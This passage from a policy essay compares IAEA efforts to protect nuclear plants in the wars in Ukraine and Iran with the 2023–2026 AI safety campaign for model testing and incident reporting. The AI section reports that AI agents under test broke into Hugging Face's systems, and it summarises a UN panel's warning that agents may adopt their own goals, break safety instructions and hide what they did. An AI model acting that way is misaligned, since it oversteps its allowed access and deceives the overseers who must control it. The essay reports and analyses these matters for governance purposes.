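The Agency could not enforce any of this, but it could monitor the plants. Grossi crossed the front line on 1 September 2022 with a team, some of whom stayed at the Zaporizhzhia plant. Agency staff have worked there in rotation ever since, and from January 2023 they also worked at Ukraine's other nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl. In December 2024 a drone hit an Agency vehicle on the road to the Zaporizhzhia plant.

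Grossi draws on information from the resident staff for his public updates on Ukraine. He has issued more than 300, which report damage, power cuts and nearby explosions, and often name the pillar or principle at stake. He rarely says who fired, so the updates are poor evidence for assigning blame, but both governments continue to let the staff in. By August 2023 the Agency had also made 21 deliveries of equipment to Ukrainian sites, worth about six million euros.

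Power cuts have been the most frequent serious breach. Operators shut down the last of the plant's six reactors in September 2022, but the fuel still gives off heat, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. When the grid fails, the plant depends on diesel generators, as Fukushima did before the tsunami flooded them. The longest cut, in the autumn of 2025, lasted about a month and ended after Grossi persuaded both armies to hold their fire while engineers repaired the lines.

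By September 2026 he had arranged seven such truces, according to *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues. They are the best evidence that the campaign has changed anyone's conduct. Two warring armies stopped shooting in agreed places because a nuclear agency asked them to. But neither side wants a meltdown, since Russia has troops at the plant and Ukraine wants it back. They might have agreed to repairs through another go-between. The truces also came after the damage, and would not have been needed if the armies had respected the fourth pillar.

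### Votes on Ukraine

Elena Sokova, the director of VCDNP, told the 2023 panel that the pillars had near-universal support among parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing the draft final document of their 2022 conference. Despite that support, the draft never took effect, because Russia rejected it for referring to the occupied plant.

At the same panel, the Swiss ambassador, Benno Laggner, suggested how governments could go further. They could mention the pillars in national statements, then refer to them in the General Conference's annual safety and security resolutions, and eventually write them into a code of conduct or a treaty, though he thought a code would be easier.

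The Conference has passed a separate resolution on Ukraine every year since 2023. The September 2025 resolution passed by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025). Ukraine's foreign ministry called this an absolute majority, but it was a majority only of those who voted or abstained, and about a third of the Agency's 180 members. The resolution asked for more than the pillars do. It called for "the urgent withdrawal of all unauthorised military" personnel and the plant's return to Ukrainian control, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA urges Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhia*. A government could therefore abstain to avoid taking sides over territory, while still believing that nobody should shell a reactor.

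A milder text in 2026 also failed to unite governments. The Board reaffirmed that attacks on the grid supplying Ukraine's nuclear plants directly threaten nuclear safety. Particle.news' *IAEA Board Censures Grid Strikes as Nuclear Safety Threat* gives the vote as 20 in favour and four against, with Russia, the United States, China and Niger opposed. The United States had never before voted against a resolution on Ukraine at the Agency. According to Babel's *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution*, which relays a Reuters story, the Americans called the text unnecessary and of no help to peace. They did not argue that attacks on the grid are safe. Three years earlier, under President Biden, the American mission had co-hosted the VCDNP panel to promote the pillars. Its ambassador, Laura Holgate, said there that the key to success was building coalitions across ideological groups.

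### The strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the nuclear complex at Isfahan and an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. The Agency found no rise in radiation outside the sites, although there was contamination inside Natanz. *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*, in the government newspaper Iran Daily, says that monitored nuclear sites were targets again in the war that began in February 2026. In Dialogue Earth's *If you are in the business of peace*, Grossi said that this second conflict had brought "continued pressure on nuclear sites".

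The Agency could do much less in Iran than in Ukraine. It had no resident safety team there, and Iran kept Agency inspectors out of the bombed sites. Grossi could not report from inside the plants or arrange repairs. He had to rely on satellite images, instruments located elsewhere and what Iran chose to disclose.

In September 2025, Iran proposed a General Conference resolution that condemned the strikes and called for a ban on attacking nuclear facilities. Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela co-sponsored it, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities*. Diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the Agency. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote and blamed American pressure. The American representative, Howard Solomon, said that the draft "distorted international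 law" and would have been "overwhelmingly defeated", as Israel National News reported. We cannot know whether he was right about the vote, but a government confident of an overwhelming victory would not normally need to raise the possibility of cutting funding.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not condemn the attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities either. An early draft at their conference in May 2026 criticised the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A later draft dropped this criticism but, at American insistence, kept a sentence that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to both decisions, and the president of the conference gave up on a final document.

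### The General Conference of September 2026

Governments arrived in Vienna already divided by the Board's vote to report Iran to the Security Council. The Conference adopted a resolution on Ukraine drafted by Canada and Ukraine. The Ukrainian foreign minister counted 63 votes in favour, according to UNN's *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026). That is one more than the year before. The Conference also adopted an Egyptian resolution on applying safeguards to all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

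Iran called for "zero tolerance" of attacks on nuclear facilities. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) that fifteen countries, including Iran, Russia and China, had declared that nobody may attack or threaten safeguarded facilities under any circumstances. Russia joined the declaration while occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Most of the governments that had voted to condemn Russia did not join the declaration.

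The Conference may also have lost its usual way of reaching agreement. *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), from the state agency RIA Novosti, quotes Russia's mission in Vienna as saying that members approved none of the five resolutions they traditionally adopt, including the one on nuclear safety. The claim needs some caution because it comes from one party to the dispute. If it is accurate, in 2026 the Conference adopted none of the yearly resolutions in which Laggner had hoped to anchor the pillars.

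### The charge of selective condemnation

Iran says that the Agency denounces some attacks and ignores others. Press TV's *New IAEA draft resolution recycles Iran 'non-compliance' myth* (2026) accuses it of complicity for pursuing Iran over inspections while ignoring two wars against Iranian sites. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, also complained that the Agency had not condemned the 2025 strikes and that the Americans were shifting blame "from the aggressor to the victim", according to Shafirko's *Россия, КНР и Нигер выступили против резолюции МАГАТЭ по Ирану*. The timing of the Board's resolution against Iran did not help the Agency. The Board passed the American-backed text on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with ten abstentions. American aircraft had bombed Iran early that day, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday.

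Grossi can defend his response to the 2025 attacks. On the first day, he stated that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances", and cited the resolutions of 1985 and 1990. He did not condemn Israel by name, but he seldom names the side responsible for attacks at Zaporizhzhia either. Defending his meetings with Vladimir Putin, he told Dialogue Earth that he would become "useless as a peacemaker" if he began by calling someone a war criminal, and that judging was for others. The same argument applies equally to Iran's attackers. He also said in 2025 that his reports on Iran gave nobody a basis for military action.

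His record supports him fairly well. In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region, he visited the nuclear plant there and warned against attacks on it. Ukraine has its own grievances, and in November 2026 it protested when he chose as a deputy from 2027 the Russian official Alexey Ferapontov, whom it accuses of helping to legitimise the occupation of Zaporizhzhia (UNN's *Глава МАГАТЭ назначил россиянина своим заместителем* (2026)).

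Grossi was as reticent about blame in 2022 as he was after Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in late 2025. Critics can point out that his candidacy gave him a personal reason to avoid offending either side, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, but it does not explain his earlier reticence.

The charge is much stronger against the member states. Their Conference has condemned Russia's conduct at Zaporizhzhia four years in a row but has never condemned the strikes on Iran. Defenders of this record can correctly say that Russia still occupies a power plant, with a risk of fallout across borders, while Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. But the Conference's texts since 1985 make no exception for a state in dispute with inspectors, and in 1981 the same bodies condemned Israel for bombing a reactor in a country that many governments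 already distrusted.

### How the attackers explain themselves

Russia denies attacking the Zaporizhzhia plant and accuses Ukraine of shelling it, which Ukraine denies. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called the Ukraine resolution null and said Russia would not carry it out, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ назвал проект резолюции МАГАТЭ по Украине ничтожным* (2026). The same day it promised to keep the plant safe in line with Russia's international obligations, according to *موسكو* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik Arabic. Russia therefore rejects the Conference's right to tell it to leave but accepts that whoever holds a nuclear plant must keep it safe. Even if these statements are insincere, they show that the Russian government thinks it would be too damaging to reject that duty openly.

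Israel and the United States openly acknowledged bombing Iran. Israel said it could not allow Iran to build a nuclear weapon, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Both argued, in effect, that the facilities were not peaceful, which is the first of the two ways around the rule. Neither claimed that nuclear facilities are ordinary targets. The Arms Control Association calls the June 2025 strikes illegal, and they are hard to reconcile with the Conference's texts, because inspectors were still working at Natanz and Fordow when the bombing started. If attackers may decide for themselves which safeguarded plants are peaceful, the rule does not protect any country they suspect of seeking a weapon.

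Yet the attackers seem to have observed a narrower rule against striking working power reactors. Iran's only one, at Bushehr, came through the strikes of June 2025, and the Arms Control Association still described it as unaffected in October 2026. An Israeli military spokesman said during the strikes that Israel had hit Bushehr, but the military soon called the statement a mistake. Grossi had warned the Security Council that an attack on Bushehr could have graver consequences than one on any other Iranian nuclear site. Russian engineers work at the plant, and Gulf states friendly to Washington get drinking water from the sea beside it, so restraint was in the attackers' interest anyway. But a norm is easier to keep when interests support it, and this one may well have contributed to the restraint.

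### Two norms of different strength

Almost all states endorse protecting nuclear plants in war as long as the text does not name the country at fault. About a third of the IAEA's members support texts that blame Russia, and fifteen governments have spoken up for Iran's nuclear sites. Support matters most from states whose forces operate near reactors, but Russia, Israel and the United States each object only when someone else does the damage.

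States have not formally adopted any further protections for nuclear plants in war since 1977. No treaty contains the pillars or the five principles, and the Security Council has never voted on either. Russia was already bound by Article 56, and with the reactors shut down, it would be very hard to argue that Zaporizhzhia had lost its protection by supplying electricity to an army.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 Conference that attacks on nuclear facilities were increasing. No attack has yet caused a major release of radiation, partly because of luck and partly because of the long shutdown at Zaporizhzhia, where the fuel gets cooler every year. The damage to inspections is easier to trace. The Security Council had warned of it in 1981, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the 2025 strikes. Grossi worries that other governments have concluded that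 a country with nuclear weapons would not have been attacked.

Governments' excuses for attacks show that there are two norms, though the Conference's resolutions treat them as one. The narrower norm protects working power reactors. It survives, because governments still deny or disown attacks on them, but the war in Ukraine has badly damaged it. The wider norm, which protects every safeguarded facility, has weakened. The American government voted to condemn an attack on such a facility in 1981, but in 2025 it carried out such an attack itself and announced it within hours.

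## AI safety: the campaign for testing and incident reporting, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners for AI safety norms began in 2023 without a statute, a budget or a technical staff, all of which the IAEA had before it promoted most of its norms. They ask the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to test each model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework, admit outside evaluators and report serious incidents. The capabilities that worry them most are helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and escaping human control. A safety framework states which of these capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

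### Researchers and companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, but none did. Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which means that some of the best-known norm entrepreneurs in AI run the companies that the norms would bind.

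The companies' safety concerns are hard to separate from their commercial interests. Several had worried about the technology long before they had anything to sell. But a company that helps write a rule can make sure it can comply with it, and testing costs a large developer relatively less than a small one.

Most of the campaign's technical content came from a small circle of researchers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that developers should test whether a model could do serious harm and whether it would tend to. A small non-profit now called METR had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That September, METR proposed responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which test results would make it strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first one that month, followed by OpenAI in December and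 Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The American government was the first to back the idea officially. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that insiders and outside experts would test their models before release. By July 2024 sixteen companies had made the same promise.

### The summits and the safety institutes

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. They agreed that developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test these models, but took on no duties themselves. Britain also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, which Bengio led.

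The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the commitments that companies have since had the most trouble keeping. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, due in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. The signatories also promised outside testing as well as their own, though only "as appropriate", and did not promise to report incidents to governments. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. China did not sign their statement.

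After the Seoul summit, governments' attention moved away from safety. The third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called an action summit, and the fourth, in New Delhi a year later, an impact summit. In Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, while China and about 60 other governments did. Britain complained that the statement offered too little on global governance and national security.

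The summits led to a group of government institutes that test models. Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley, and ten members formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from both companies before the end of the year. Neither institute had a legal right to demand access. In 2025 the institutes and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network's new name referred to measurement and evaluation.

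The UN provides a platform with wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another platform, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries, and safety is only part of its agenda. Seventeen Chinese companies had already signed their own safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024.

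### An accident in a test

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the breach between May and July.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the breach, releasing it on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that all three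 had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel's brief was more careful than the headlines about it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

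Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The charge could damage the panel even though it has no bearing on whether the breach happened, because a panel that can only advise depends on its reputation for independence from both industry and politics.

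### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On the day of the panel's warning, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

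The request to companies is oddly drafted, since a company can test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The clause on an institution is cautious. It commits nobody to create one, so a government could sign it without deciding whether it wanted something like an IAEA for AI.

Reports disagree on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, and the list of names confirms this. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Two Finnish leaders signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute gives 22 countries, evidently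 because it counted leaders instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 the next day. That may be a miscount, or another country may have joined, since the call remained open.

The governments that did not sign matter more. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. None of the 20 signatories has a leading frontier AI developer on its territory.

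### The Security Council meeting

In his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle the industry's growth (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

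The next day, France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened a meeting on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Bengio also briefed the members. The companies' requests resembled those in the Finnish and Norwegian call. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* in Hürriyet Daily News, he also asked for common testing standards and a way to report serious incidents internationally.

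Bengio went further than the executives. He wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). A shared reporting system can't work if one company reports as a breach what another would file as a software fault.

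The governments on the Council disagreed over who should make the rules. France wanted them written within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency arrangements and international cooperation. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the Russian delegate accepted that humans must control AI but said each state should decide how. Speaking for the United States, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practice.

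Kratsios's position is compatible with testing, which an American government centre still carries out. It resembles the position of governments that accept the duty to guard plutonium but not the IAEA's right to check. Trump's remarks are harder to interpret that way because, according to the same ABC News page, he continued to call fears about AI a "hoax". The United States and China also differed less than the speeches suggested. When Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he promised important discussions on AI, and Xi said that the two countries shared a responsibility to keep it under human control.

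Campaigners thought the week had produced too little. In a statement, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for cooperation but wanted every country to require licences, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Market exclusion is the closest proposal in the AI debate to a condition of supply, though the buyer sets the terms instead of the seller.

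### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron tried to turn the September speeches into commitments. On 9 November he chaired a call with other leaders and company heads, and nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

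Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which covers the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began. But they are to support outside evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels, and all the signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive.

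The declaration's language is weaker on incidents. The signatories make a general commitment to share information, but only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Two months after the UN panel's warning, they had not agreed on what to report, to whom or by when. The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That is a fair description, since the declaration provides no penalty and appoints no one to check compliance.

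The list of companies is stronger than the list of governments in that it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which signed although the US government had just rejected global rules. A norm can therefore reach American developers without their government's support. But Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. Several signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, do not build the most capable general models.

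Only five governments signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. Together, the two texts have the support of 24 countries, about an eighth of the UN's members. Norms have sometimes spread without the great powers, as the ban on anti-personnel mines did, but that treaty's supporters had mines of their own to give up.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain stayed out of the September call but has since become the most active government in the campaign. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined Macron's call in November and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to warn him that companies are using AI to build their next models. The institute found evidence that this is speeding up development, but called it "highly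 uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involved. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage of the warning that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

Burnham told the committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered other countries the institute's help.

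The G20 is a sensible forum because all six AI powers missing from the September call belong to it. It also gives each of them a chance to weaken the text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, Burnham must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable.

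He also has a weakness at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek agreement abroad before it introduces an AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament. American diplomats were in a similar position when they urged other countries to ratify the nuclear security Amendment before Congress had acted. Alongside Britain's effort, Norway plans a regional one, with frontier safety as its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

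### From promise to law

While diplomats negotiated declarations, three American states and the European Union wrote parts of the norms into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

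In the EU, the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code goes further than SB 53 by normally calling for outside evaluators to assess a model that may pose serious risks before its release.

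| Rules | Deadline for a first report, once the developer learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

A developer that sells in California, the EU and New York will probably organise its staff around the shortest deadline that could apply: California's 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, the EU's two days when critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and New York's 72 hours in most other cases. Definitions matter at least as much as deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer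 to get round its controls, but only if the deception points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face meets those conditions. It fits more easily into the EU's category for cybersecurity breaches.

The California law is also limited because each company writes its own framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its published rules, but not for choosing lenient ones. A developer may also change its rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The nuclear transport codes likewise gave legal force to a text that somebody else had written, but carriers could not edit that text.

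These laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York has nevertheless opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

### What the companies did

Most of the large American developers kept the central Seoul promise, though not all on time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. xAI issued a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. In between, it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report.

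Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first account of its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said the first version had been an experimental release. When OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, a spokesperson said it was not a frontier model. Both companies in effect argued that the norm did not cover their case, as one would expect from companies that accept the norm.

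*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), is the best comparative study, though it covers the older White House promises. It scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83. The average for protecting trained model files from theft was only 17 per cent. A company may do more than it discloses, especially on security, so the scores are a better measure of openness, which was part of what the companies had promised, than of safety.

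Some companies have also rewritten their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help while its competitors carried on, and promised more openness about risks instead. This argument is serious because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But dropping the pledge also removes the part of the framework that was supposed to hold when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

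OpenAI's spending on safety has also proved hard to rely on. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future superhuman systems, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

At the Security Council, Altman denied that competition leaves his company no choice about its pace. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said. "We will do so in the future." ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace. The releases do not prove bad faith, since both men promised to slow down only if they saw a threat. But the companies decide what counts as a threat, so outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies.

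Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more definite standard on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word in a text.

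Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without improving its prediction of text. Kaplan's objections are strong, but they concern the choice of measure rather than the idea of a limit. Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear and specific norms to spread more easily, but even a specific norm would encourage the wrong behaviour if it relied on a poor measure.

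### Where each norm stands

Endorsement was widest at the start. The United States and China, the two critical states, signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither has signed the texts of autumn 2026, which would commit them to more. The companies have been steadier supporters than the American government, at least in their statements.

Formal adoption has come through a state legislature, a route with no close parallel in the nuclear cases. California could bind most of the leading American developers despite federal objections because they have their headquarters there. For these norms, it is nearly a critical state in its own right. No legislature outside China has comparable power over Chinese developers.

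The evidence on companies' conduct depends heavily on what they choose to publish. When companies fall short of the norms, they usually claim an exception or point to their rivals, and few call the norms illegitimate. Pointing to rivals is the more worrying excuse because every company can use it at once.

Publishing a safety framework is the norm that has spread furthest. It passed a tipping point among large American developers in 2024 and early 2025, when most of them adopted it in response to a summit deadline and their competitors' example. California law now requires it. Companies have not internalised the norm, since they still debate and rewrite what a framework must contain. Testing for dangerous capabilities has spread through the same companies and is probably closer to becoming professional habit, because their own engineers want the results. Both norms are still in the emergence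 stage among countries.

The norm of admitting outside evaluators is also still emerging. Companies mostly decide who may test a model and for how long, and the first compulsory audits in an American state are more than a year away. The promises of 2023 and 2024 barely covered incident reporting. Since the Hugging Face breach, nearly everyone in the campaign has asked for it, and California and the EU already set legal deadlines for it. There is still no agreed definition of an incident, and no international body has the job of receiving the reports.

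## Whether the IAEA's method would work for AI

The IAEA spread most of its norms through written standards, expert visits and persuasion. An international AI body could use the same methods without any right to inspect. Advocates of such a body have cited the IAEA as a model since 2023, but they are usually thinking of its inspectors.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Quartz reported that companies would begin by listing requirements that countries might impose. The agency would deal with existential risks and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. António Guterres also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, and Altman suggested a regulator modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well, according to the Bulletin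 of the Atomic Scientists (2024). According to an essay published by the think tank CIRSD, the AI expert Gary Marcus supported the idea of an IAEA for AI, but several nuclear experts advised against copying their field too closely.

The early proposals had little detail, but Belfield (2024) added some in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His proposed International AI Agency would write standards for frontier AI, monitor whether developers keep to them, and share the technology's benefits. A policy brief written the same year for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks advising the G20, argued that the IAEA was a better model than the civil aviation organisation ICAO because aviation is a self-contained industry and AI is not. This reason is weak because nuclear power is also fairly self-contained.

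In September 2026 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, joined the campaign. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) urged governments to treat AI as they had treated nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Four days later Finland and Norway published their call to explore a new institution. Governments as a group have shown less interest. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay by a law professor who worked on the UN's 2024 AI report, says that when UN members discussed the matter that year, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

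Most proposals do not distinguish between the IAEA's inspections, its sharing of benefits and its promotion of norms. The Agency's inspectors check whether nuclear material has gone missing, and its safety reviewers come only when a government invites them, so Belfield is mistaken in writing that it monitors the safety of nuclear power plants to ensure that companies and states comply. Distinguishing inspections from norms matters because inspection rights need a treaty and norms often do not. For someone promoting a norm, inspections and benefits are useful mainly as things to offer or withhold.

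### What researchers take from the nuclear record

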